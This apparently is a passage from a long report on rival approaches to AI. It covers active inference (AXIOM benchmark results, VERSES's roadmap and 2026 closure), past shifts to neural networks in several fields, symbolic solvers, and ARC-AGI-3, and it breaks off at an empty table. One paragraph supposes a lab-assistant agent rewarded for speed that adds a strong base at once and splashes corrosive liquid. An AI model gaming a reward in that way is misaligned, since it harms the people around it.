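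AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. Planning took up much of the time saved, so 10,000 steps took about half an hour with either AXIOM or BBF, and two and a half hours with DreamerV3.

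The team ran BBF and DreamerV3 for 100,000 steps in Gold and Hunt to check that the games were not simply too hard for them. In Hunt, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's 10,000-step performance, but needed ten times as much data, and DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM. This is good evidence that AXIOM learns such games from much less experience.

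AXIOM is weaker evidence for active inference as a theory of action. Removing information gain, the term that distinguishes expected free energy from ordinary reward, raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Early in a game, collisions are informative because AXIOM can't yet predict them, so it repeats them and loses points. Some of the improvement is misleading. In Cross, where the player must get across a busy road, the version without information gain stopped trying after a few collisions and stayed where it was, which loses no points but never wins. The team expects information gain to matter more in games that are hard to explore, which is plausible, but these ten games can't confirm it. Even the standard version gave information gain a weight of only 0.1, and with that weight the agent in the slot machine example would have chosen the known machine.

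Merging clusters mattered far more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM therefore seems to succeed mostly because it learns a compact model of objects and how they interact.

### What the designers built in

According to *AXIOM*, that model's main limitation is that its designers engineered its core priors, the assumptions it starts with, instead of having the system discover them. They assumed that a scene consists of separate objects, that each object has one colour and a simple extent in width and height, that it moves in a series of linear stretches, and that only the nearest other object affects it. These assumptions suit Gameworld very well, as one would expect given that the same team designed the games.

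Given a photograph of a person in a striped shirt, AXIOM would probably split the person into several objects because of the many colours. In a snooker break, many balls collide at once. The team plans to learn such priors from data and expects that this would help AXIOM move on to Atari games and Minecraft, both of which DreamerV3 can already play.

Adding more knowledge by hand improved AXIOM's scores further. In another version, the researchers set the distance at which objects interact for each game instead of letting the system learn it. This raised the score in Cross from −68 to −18 and in Drive from −49 to −22, ahead of both rivals. The gains show how easily a person can add knowledge to such a system and how much the results depend on someone doing so.

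The comparison also doesn't show how much of AXIOM's lead comes from active inference and how much from its built-in object-based design. Neural networks can have object-based designs too. *AXIOM* discusses several, including OC-STORM and SPARTAN, but compares its system only with BBF and DreamerV3, which have to learn about objects from raw images. According to VERSES AI's *VERSES Research Summary*, an outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics, validated the results. Validation makes an error in the scores less likely, but it can't show how much each factor contributed to the lead.

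### The 2022 timetable

VERSES had ambitions far beyond small games. It funded a white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, and first released it in December 2022. In it, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) set out a roadmap for active inference. They argued that AI should grow by joining many small intelligences into larger ones, as they believe nature does, and not merely by adding data, parameters or layers. The roadmap's stage zero is the AI of the time, including deep learning, and four further stages follow, each with a timeframe.

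| Stage | What the system can do | Timeframe | Due, counting from December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Plan in order to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | 2 years | December 2024 |
| Sophisticated | Plan by considering what it would believe after each action | 4 years | December 2026 |
| Sympathetic | Take the perspective of its users and other AI systems | 8 years | December 2030 |
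| Shared | Form a collective intelligence with people and other systems | 16 years | December 2038 |

Friston and colleagues use "sentient" to mean responsive to sensory input, and they stress that such a system need not be conscious. They equate the sophisticated stage with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve problems in any field at least as well as humans, and the shared stage with superintelligence.

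It is hard to say exactly what would count as meeting a deadline, because the roadmap rates each stage on four levels of implementation (theory, proof of principle, deployment at scale and brain-like hardware) without specifying which level the timeframe refers to. In 2022, it already listed the theory and proof of principle for the sentient stage as established. AXIOM would qualify as another proof of principle, since it plans for both reward and information. In April 2025, four months after the sentient stage was due, VERSES launched Genius, a commercial product meant to help businesses make predictions and decisions under uncertainty.

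The sophisticated stage has a similar problem. A small program could meet its technical definition by planning over its own future beliefs in a simple maze, and the roadmap listed a provisional proof of principle for this in 2022. If the stage instead means reaching AGI, a far stronger claim, the forecast has failed. Besides AXIOM, the main results in VERSES's own research summary are a method for building 3D scenes from images and a robot system that rearranges objects. VERSES described Gameworld as directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar games, but success in games or robotics does not amount to general intelligence. Counting from January 2024, a date that appears on a copy of the white paper, would move the deadline to January 2028, which looks little more attainable.

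ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the white paper. Over the next four years, the most general AI systems came from deep learning, the stage the roadmap treated as its starting point.

### VERSES closes its research and Stanhope raises money

On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board cited the company's limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. David Scott, who became interim chief executive in February, said the company was by then already facing "extreme liquidity constraints". Over the next four months it tried to raise money, merge with another company or sell assets, but could not complete a deal.

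Friston resigned as chief science officer, and VERSES gave no reason. The president, James Hendrickson, and the chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, also resigned, after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters.

Stanhope AI, the other company, fared better that year. Friston and the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran co-founded it in 2023 to develop active inference for machines that must adapt to uncertain surroundings, in industries such as manufacturing and aerospace. UCLB's *Stanhope AI secures $8m to accelerate next‑generation, brain‑inspired intelligence* (2026) reports that the company raised $8 million in February 2026, after £2.3 million in 2024, and planned to expand its field trials during the year. UCLB is UCL's commercial arm, and the university's technology fund is an investor, so UCLB has an interest in presenting the company favourably. In April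 2026, David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised almost 140 times Stanhope's $8 million.

### Why has active inference fallen behind?

The closure of VERSES and the slow progress of active inference may have different causes. A shortage of money is the best-supported explanation for the closure, because the company gave it as a reason and failed to pay some wages. Management may also have contributed. Two senior executives left in a dispute with the board, and VERSES was trying to run a wide research programme while building a product for businesses. But a company running out of money often looks badly managed, and it is hard to tell from outside which problem came first.

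A lack of money doesn't explain AXIOM's limits nearly as well. Ten half-hour runs of each of ten games take 50 hours on a single GPU, which almost any laboratory could afford. More money would have paid for more researchers, who might have found a way to learn the priors. Investors may also have stayed away because the results were limited, in which case slow progress partly caused the shortage of money.

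Unsuitable hardware, the problem Hooker called the hardware lottery, probably didn't hold AXIOM back, since it ran on the same GPU as its rivals and updated its model faster. Hardware could matter more for active inference systems that pass small messages between variables. AXIOM may also scale poorly to larger scenes because it compares every pixel with every object. With 33,600 pixels and a maximum of 32 objects, it needs about a million comparisons per frame. A high-definition image with 1,000 objects would need about 2 billion. GPUs are good at repetitive calculations of this kind, but they would still have to do nearly 2,000 times as many per frame.

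The engineered priors are the best-documented technical obstacle. They help explain why AXIOM learns quickly and why its designers did not expect it to handle Atari games without further work. It is less certain whether this is a weakness of active inference itself, since the mathematics of free energy works with any generative model, including one built from neural networks. But a system that learned its own model from nothing might need as much data as DreamerV3 and lose its main advantage.

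VERSES's failure should therefore change our view of the method only a little. Suppose someone had given active inference a 20% chance of competing with the leading approaches on a large scale. Suppose also that a company like VERSES would fail 70% of the time if the method could compete and 95% of the time if it couldn't. By Bayes' rule, the failure lowers the 20% to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 16%.

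These numbers are invented, but any realistic figures would give a modest change, because most young companies fail whatever their technology. For the same reason, Stanhope's funding is weak evidence in the other direction. AXIOM's scores are better evidence about the method than either company's finances are.

### The case for active inference

Data efficiency is the most convincing argument for active inference. In Hunt, AXIOM needed a tenth of the experience that BBF did. At the previous section's costs per trial, cutting 100,000 trials to 10,000 would save about $36 for a language model learning to program, but almost $29,000 for a robot learning a new skill. A robot in a disaster zone or on another planet may not get 100,000 attempts, whatever the budget. A system could be valuable for such uses even if it never matched a language model's general knowledge.

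Supporters also point to the explicit treatment of uncertainty. An active inference agent can distinguish between knowing that two outcomes are equally likely and having no idea which to expect, and can look for more information in the second case. Friston and colleagues add that people can query such a model's beliefs and examine how it reached a conclusion, which is difficult with a large neural network.

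AXIOM gives this some support. Its researchers could plot where on the screen the system expected to gain or lose points. When they changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game, its performance often dropped because it classified the recoloured objects as new types. The researchers then set the identity model to ignore colour and rely on shape, which prevented the drop in games such as Explode. This did not help in Hunt or Fruits, where rewards and hazards have the same shape. *AXIOM* did not test whether the system's probabilities were accurate, for example whether events it gave a probability of 80% happened about 80% of the time.

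Wen argues that as AI agents learn more from their own experience, people have to write reward functions for more tasks and correct them whenever an agent finds a harmful way to score well. Wen imagines an AI laboratory assistant told to finish a chemical test efficiently. If the sample turns unexpectedly acidic, an agent rewarded for speed might add a strong base at once and splash corrosive liquid. An active inference agent that prefers to avoid spills and protect the sample would measure the acidity first, because it gains from reducing its uncertainty.

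But someone has to specify those preferences too, so active inference only moves some of the work from the reward function to the preference distribution. AXIOM, for example, used the game's score. An engineer could also give the first agent penalties for spills and damage. Active inference does give agents a general reason to check before acting, which could be valuable when mistakes are serious and designers can't foresee every danger. But the same information-seeking term led AXIOM to repeat collisions, so it doesn't guarantee caution.

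### An experiment that could decide the question

A fair test would separate the effects of the components that AXIOM combines. Researchers could build eight agents, one for each combination of three choices: built-in objects or none, Bayesian mixture models or neural networks, and planning with or without information gain. An independent group would design 20 new games and keep them secret until the developers had fixed all their settings. The games would range from a few plain shapes to textured scenes with many interacting objects, and some would give rewards only after long sequences of actions. Each agent would have the same limits on computing power and tuning, and would play for 10,000 and then 100,000 steps. Researchers would record each agent's scores and how often its predictions came true at each level of confidence.

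Such a test would be fairly cheap. Eight agents playing 20 games ten times each makes 1,600 runs. If every run took as long as DreamerV3's two and a half hours, the shorter test would need 4,000 GPU hours and the longer one 40,000. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing for both tests would cost $88,000, about 1% of what Stanhope raised in February. Salaries would be extra.

If neural networks with built-in objects learned as quickly as the mixture models, AXIOM's advantage would come from its assumptions about objects, which any approach can adopt. If the mixture models still led at both budgets and in the complex scenes, the advantage would come from Bayesian learning itself, which would be a good reason for much larger tests. If information gain improved scores in the games with hidden rewards, that would support the theory of action, which the results from the original ten games did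 not. If the mixture models led only in the plain games, more money or computing power would be unlikely to help until researchers found a way for the system to learn its own priors.

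## How earlier approaches to AI were overtaken

Like active inference, neural networks spent decades behind rival approaches. They then replaced the leading methods in speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation, Go and protein structure prediction within about ten years. In other fields, the established methods stayed ahead by improving or by incorporating neural networks. These cases give some idea of how quickly a leading approach can be overtaken and how much warning people had.

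### Speech recognition

For about three decades before 2010, the best speech recognisers used hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of hidden states, each corresponding to part of a sound, and give a probability for every step from one state to the next. A second component, the Gaussian mixture model, measured how well each short slice of the recording fitted each state.

Researchers measured progress in speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives word error rates for leading systems of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. The error rate fell by about 15% a year in the late 1990s and about 6% a year after that. These rates are approximate because the figures come from different evaluations, but progress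 with the old method was evidently slowing.

Researchers had tried neural networks for speech recognition around 1990. Hinton, Deng and colleagues explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that those networks had only one hidden layer (a layer of artificial neurons between input and output), because the computers and training methods of the time could not handle more. The networks did not outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. By the late 2000s, better training methods had made deeper networks practical, and GPUs made training 10 to 100 times faster.

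Deep networks had their first success in speech recognition in 2009 on TIMIT, a data set small enough for quick experiments. Hinton and colleagues collected results in which the best deep network got 20.5% of speech sounds wrong, a modest improvement on the 21.7% for the best Gaussian mixture system. They warned that improvements on TIMIT do not always carry over to harder tasks.

This one did carry over. With 309 hours of training speech, a deep network had an error rate of 18.5% on one Switchboard test, compared with 27.4% for a Gaussian mixture system trained on the same recordings. That reduction of about a third equalled roughly six and a half years of progress at the 2000–2004 rate. But a more elaborate Gaussian mixture system trained on 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.6%, so the network's main advantage over the best older system was that it needed less than a sixth of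 the data. Deep networks reduced errors less on other tasks, by 7% for broadcast news and 23% for Google's voice input.

Much of the old system survived. The network replaced the Gaussian mixture, but the hidden Markov model stayed, and the old system supplied the labels for training the new one. Yu, Seide and Li, three of the Microsoft researchers involved, say their design combines the classic neural network hybrids with established speech techniques and newer training. According to Reddy, in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, researchers could therefore keep using decades of earlier speech technology. That probably helps explain why teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM had all made the change by 2012, three years after the TIMIT result.

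Progress then sped up. On another Switchboard test, the error rate fell from 16.1% in 2012 to 8.0% in 2015, or about 21% a year, although IBM's 2015 system also used more than six times as much training speech. Saon and colleagues extrapolated from the historical trend and expected machines to reach human accuracy within a decade. A system slightly outperformed professional transcribers the following year, partly because a new measurement had put the human error rate at 5.9% instead of about 4%. By 2022 the best published figure was 4.3%, but *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) points out that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data.

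### Image recognition

The change was more abrupt in image recognition. From 2010, an annual contest gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. The teams' programs then had to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph and failed only if all five were wrong.

The winners of the ImageNet challenge in 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed features, such as formulas for describing edges and textures, into a simple classifier. Their error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 a convolutional neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, scored 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives 26.2% for that year's runner-up, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

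AlexNet arrived about three years ahead of the trend in image recognition error rates. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and at that pace AlexNet's drop of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years instead of one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this estimate and two others: four years if one expects the error rate to fall by the same percentage each year, and six if one extrapolates the reciprocal of the error rate. All three estimates rest on a trend of only two data points.

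The field switched to deep learning almost at once. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet contest's classification task in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. A year later, the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% by 2015, a drop of about 40% a year, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. A trained person's error rate on the task is about 5%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the task after 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%.

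Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation were 23 years old when AlexNet won. LeCun and two other pioneers wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" them, though they had succeeded on smaller problems. Banks used such networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and in 2011 one recognised German traffic signs more accurately than people did. ImageNet supplied far more training pictures than earlier data sets, and GPUs made it possible to train on that many.

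### Translation, Go and protein structure

Until 2016, Google Translate used phrase-based statistical translation, which looks up likely translations of short phrases and arranges them into a plausible sentence. By then the method was improving slowly. On one English–German test, the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based system gained only about one BLEU point between 2013 and 2016. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale.

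Researchers had published small neural translation experiments, with tiny vocabularies, as early as 1997. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained LSTMs to translate English into French and scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37 for the best system. On the English–German test, neural translation still trailed in 2015 but led by about three points a year later, after researchers found better ways to handle rare words and to learn from untranslated text. In September 2016 Google announced that its neural system made 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one, as judged by bilingual raters on several major language pairs.

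In Go, the leading method from 2006 was Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, largely at random. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones, so progress can be measured by how many a program needs to beat a professional. In 2008 a program beat a professional with nine extra stones, and in 2013 another did so with four, a gain of about one stone a year.

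AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 without a handicap. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it beat one of the strongest, Crazy Stone, in 77% of games even after giving it a four-stone handicap. At a rate of one stone a year, that lead represents more than four years of progress. Researchers had tried neural networks in Go since the 1990s with little success, but in 2014 a network that only predicted experts' moves, without any search, beat the traditional program GNU Go 97% of the time. Within about two years of AlphaGo's first win, the other leading programs had added similar networks, and all of them kept the tree search.

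Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years the CASP contest tests prediction methods on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. It scores each prediction from 0 to 100, based roughly on how much of the chain is in the right place. The leading programs assembled fragments of known structures and searched for arrangements with low energy. On the hardest targets, the best program's typical score stayed at about 40 or below for the ten years up to 2016.

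DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 59 on difficult targets in the 2018 protein structure prediction contest, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. Neural networks had predicted simpler features of proteins since 1988. The warning sign of this advance came in 2016, when predictions of which parts of a protein chain touch reached 47% accuracy, up from 27% two years earlier, partly because of deep networks. AlphaFold also depended on the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century. DeepMind released the code in 2021, and most of the leading entries in the 2022 contest built on it.

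### The five changes compared

In the table, the age of an idea is the time from early attempts to use neural networks on that type of task to the first major win. The switch is the time from the first strong result until most leading groups used the new method. Both estimates involve some judgement.

| Field | Old method | Progress before the change | Age of the new idea | Jump | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
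| Speech | Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures | Errors fell 6% a year | About 20 years | A third fewer errors with equal data | 3 years (2009–2012) |
| Images | Hand-designed features | Errors fell 9% in one year | 23 years | Error rate from 25.8% to 16.4% | 1 year (2012–2013) |
| Translation | Phrase-based statistics | About 1 BLEU point in 3 years | 19 years | 60% fewer errors at Google | 2 years (2014–2016) |
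| Go | Monte Carlo tree search | About 1 stone a year | About 20 years | More than 4 stones | 2 years (2015–2017) |
| Protein structure | Fragment assembly | Very little in 10 years | 30 years | Score from 40 to 59, then 87 | 2 to 4 years (2018–2022) |

In speech, images and Go, the initial jump equalled three to seven years of earlier progress, which an old method might have matched with a few good years. The faster progress afterwards mattered more. If the error rate in image recognition had fallen by only 9% a year after AlexNet, it would have been about 12% in 2015 instead of 3.57%. Protein structure prediction is the exception, because the old method had almost stopped improving and the jump was enormous.

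### Where the older approach kept up

SAT solvers, which test whether logical formulas can be made true, belong to symbolic AI, and their developers have kept improving them without switching to neural networks. The field had its own revolution in the late 1990s. Earlier solvers tried values for the variables and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Newer conflict-driven solvers also identify which choices caused the contradiction and record a rule that prevents the same mistake. This design still led the field two decades later.

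In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) measured how much of the progress came from better programs and how much from faster computers. They ran three old solvers and three modern ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the programs solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
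|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 71 to 93 (average 80) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 (average 94) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

On average, a faster computer alone added 27 solved problems and better software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the gain appeared only when modern solvers ran on modern machines, so it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. The count of solved problems is also a crude measure, since the last few may be much harder than the first hundred. Fichte and colleagues caution that other solvers or problems might give different results.

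Integer-programming solvers have a similar history. They find the best plan that meets a set of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns crews to flights. Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 and found that the software had become about 50 times faster and computers about 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup at 1,000 to 1 million times and stresses that no single technique explains it. Engineers added better ways to simplify problems, rule out bad solutions and guess good ones, and recently began to use GPUs.

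Estimates of the pace differ widely. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from software alone between 1991 and 2015, or 76% a year, whereas a 50-fold gain over 19 years is only 23% a year. The periods and test problems differ, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their average leaves out the most striking progress, on problems that the old solvers could not finish. Some of the figures also come from people with a commercial interest in the results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes 21 years of steady gains that outpaced Moore's law, but the head of the solver company Gurobi both designed the benchmark and did the analysis. However, the tests stopped any solver that took too long, which made the early versions look faster than they were, so the true gain may have been larger.

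Stockfish, the leading traditional chess engine, stayed competitive by replacing part of its design with a neural network. It had relied on very fast tree search and a hand-written formula for judging positions. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat it in a 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, using a design Yu Nasu had invented for shogi (Japanese chess). A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the previous result instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The change raised Stockfish's rating by roughly 100 points, enough to score about 64% against the earlier version, and Stockfish went back to winning most of the major computer championships. The developers kept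 the search but later deleted the hand-written formula.

In all three fields, then, the older approach kept its lead for a long time while progress was fast. SAT and integer-programming solvers were also protected because their users often need proof that an answer is correct or the best possible, which a neural network's guess does not provide. Speech and image recognition did not require such proof.

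### How often does progress jump?

A few well-known cases may mislead us about how technical progress usually goes. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticise a 2010 report to the American president for generalising about algorithms from linear solvers alone. To get a broader sample, they searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 algorithm families. Each family consists of all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

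They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with the problem size, n. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n·log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of n/log₂ n, which is about 100 for a list of a thousand items and 50,000 for a list of a million.

Progress was uneven. Nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median rate was 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Even at one billion, only 43% of the families improved faster than computer hardware. Some of the families that did not improve had already reached the mathematical optimum, and others may have attracted little attention.

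Gains also came in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so families typically went long periods without improvement, with one or two jumps. Solver progress looks much smoother because it averages many techniques over many problems. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, which include most of machine learning, so their percentages don't directly measure progress in rival approaches to AI. But they make it doubtful that an average rate for algorithms could predict the progress of any particular one.

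AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, looked for jumps across technology more widely. It extrapolated each past trend and measured how many years ahead of it each new data point arrived. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two a year and now stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has arrived 95 years early, because a gain of 200 would normally take 100 years.

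The survey covered 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That is an upper bound on how common they are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. The two AI trends in the survey, image recognition and chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, had no jump of even ten years. The survey did not cover Go or protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold's results would probably have been a jump of more than ten years.

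*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a commentary on the survey, describes how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner a few years later. Aeroplanes got faster every year but could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped, although the speed and range of aeroplanes had improved steadily. Anyone following aeroplanes as well as ships could have predicted the jump.

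Neural networks had something similar to a minimum range. They improved for years on handwritten digits and short recordings, but could not compete on the main benchmarks until there was enough data and computing power to train large ones. Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. This happened in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, although Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Speech and image recognition fit this pattern well.

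### Old ideas, new computers

Most of the winners were old ideas that became practical as computing power and data grew. Speech recognition offers unusually direct evidence, because Hinton and colleagues reported results on modern data for a network with one hidden layer, the kind researchers used around 1990. Its error rate on one Switchboard test was 26.0%, worse than the Gaussian mixture model's 23.6%. Adding neighbouring slices of sound to its input cut the error rate to 22.4%, and using seven layers cut it to 17.1%. With new data, the old design would therefore have won narrowly at best. A larger win also required depth, which the computers of 1990 could not provide.

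New inventions mattered less than people thought at the time. Researchers had credited much of the breakthrough to pretraining, which in this case meant training the network one layer at a time before the main training, but Hinton and colleagues found that it reduced the Switchboard error rate by less than one percentage point. Invention mattered more for AlphaFold, whose designers rebuilt the system almost completely between 2018 and 2020, and its score rose by 28 points. The transformer was also a new design in 2017 and displaced LSTMs within a few years, although the attention mechanism at its centre dates from 2014.

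An idea's age also depends partly on where one starts counting. One could date neural translation from 1997 or from 2014, when the first competitive systems appeared. Counting from 2014, it was two years old when Google adopted it. Almost any method has precursors, so finding an old one for every successful method is less informative than it seems.

### The challengers that failed

Small-scale successes preceded all five changes, but also many failures. Expert systems, which apply if-then rules supplied by specialists, had some of the best early results in the history of AI. In a 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, expert judges approved 65% of its prescriptions for meningitis patients. None of the Stanford specialists in the comparison scored above 62.5%. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. Other expert systems did reach the market in the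 1980s, and one that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But large collections of rules were expensive to write and hard to maintain, and most of the industry had collapsed by the early 1990s.

From 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry also spent more than ¥50 billion over about ten years on the Fifth Generation project, which developed parallel computers for logical reasoning. The engineers built working machines, but the project did not produce the conversation and translation software its founders had hoped for. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones. Symbolic AI fell behind even though it had hardware designed for it, which weakens the idea that approaches lose mainly because the hardware does not suit them.

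A better theory does not guarantee success either. The ellipsoid method for linear programming has been proven to keep its running time manageable as problems grow, while the older simplex method has no such proof. Yet according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of the ellipsoid method has performed well in practice, while improved versions of the simplex method have achieved astonishing results.

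Unlike these failures, most are not famous. Fichte and colleagues found that the source code of siege, one of the best SAT solvers of 2003, seems to be lost, and that another successful solver from that period does not run on modern systems. They compare the search for such programs to "digging through a burnt library". If successful programs from twenty years ago are this hard to recover, the unsuccessful ones have mostly disappeared.

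Suppose 100 challengers appear and five win. All five winners had promising small-scale results, but so did 45 of the 95 losers. A historian who studied only the winners would find promising early results every time. Someone watching at the time would have seen 50 promising challengers, of which 45 went on to lose. Early results would still have been useful, because a promising challenger was twice as likely to win as one picked at random (10% versus 5%).

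The five successes also provide much less evidence than five independent ones would, because they involved the same approach, the same kind of chip, the same decade and some of the same people. Sutskever, for example, worked on AlexNet, the 2014 translation system and AlphaGo. Once deep networks had succeeded in speech and images, researchers in other fields had good reason to try them. It may be more accurate to count the five successes as one large change that spread through five fields. In that case, the short switching times in the table describe how fast a proven approach spreads, and an approach that had not already succeeded in another field could take much longer.

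A fairer estimate of the odds would need a list of challengers drawn up before the results were known, such as every method with its own session at the main AI conferences of 1990. Sherry and Thompson came closest by taking every suitable family from their textbooks, whether or not it had improved. But textbooks also leave out most of the ideas that never worked.

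## How approaches borrow from each other

Developers of a leading approach can keep it from being overtaken by adopting a challenger's best idea, as Stockfish's developers did when they added a neural network to the chess engine. Language-model companies have done the same with ideas from reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Developers of rival approaches also borrow from language models, and some may eventually use these models to do research. Borrowing tends to narrow the gaps between approaches, which makes it harder for a rival to keep an advantage long enough to take the lead.

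### What language models have taken

Reinforcement learning is probably the most important idea that language model developers have borrowed. They adopted its trial-and-error training for reasoning models but left out other parts of the approach. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, whereas a reasoning model starts from trillions of words of human text. A reinforcement learning agent can also keep learning for as long as it acts. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it can keep what it learns about a new task only in its notes or its record of the conversation.

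Starting from human text may limit where the method works. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can check their answers exactly. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that a system that doesn't start from human text can go further.

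Researchers working on language models have borrowed the idea of solving a puzzle by writing a program from symbolic AI. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, had a computer try combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Such a search soon becomes too large, because 100 operations can be combined into 100 million four-step programs and a trillion six-step ones.

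A language model can instead write a few plausible programs, run them on the examples and revise the ones that fail. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top systems in the 2025 competition similarly proposed solutions, checked them and tried again. They kept the symbolic idea of an explicit answer that a computer can test, but gave up exhaustive search. Trying every combination of four steps will either find a program that works or show that no four-step program does. When a language model fails to find a program, one may still exist.

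In mathematics, a language model can write a proof in a formal language, and a symbolic program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. An accepted proof is as reliable as the checker, however the model found it. In robotics, many of the controllers discussed earlier contain a language model that can already interpret instructions, so the scarce robot data is needed mainly to teach movement.

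### The ARC-AGI-3 games

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well an AI system explores and learns in unfamiliar games. Supporters of world models and active inference consider both skills strengths of their approaches.

The test has 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out even the aim of the game. New rules appear as the levels get harder. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two people completed it.

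If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system scores

level score = (h/a)²

up to a maximum slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

Language models did badly at first. A small convolutional network called StochasticGoose won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the game states it had seen. Both explored as much as they could to find a solution by chance. The best language model at the full launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, though the preview's final scores are not comparable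 with later ones because they came from only three hidden games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why the models failed. Most often, they noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its sixth move how to rotate a container and pour paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching keys for Breakout.

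Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
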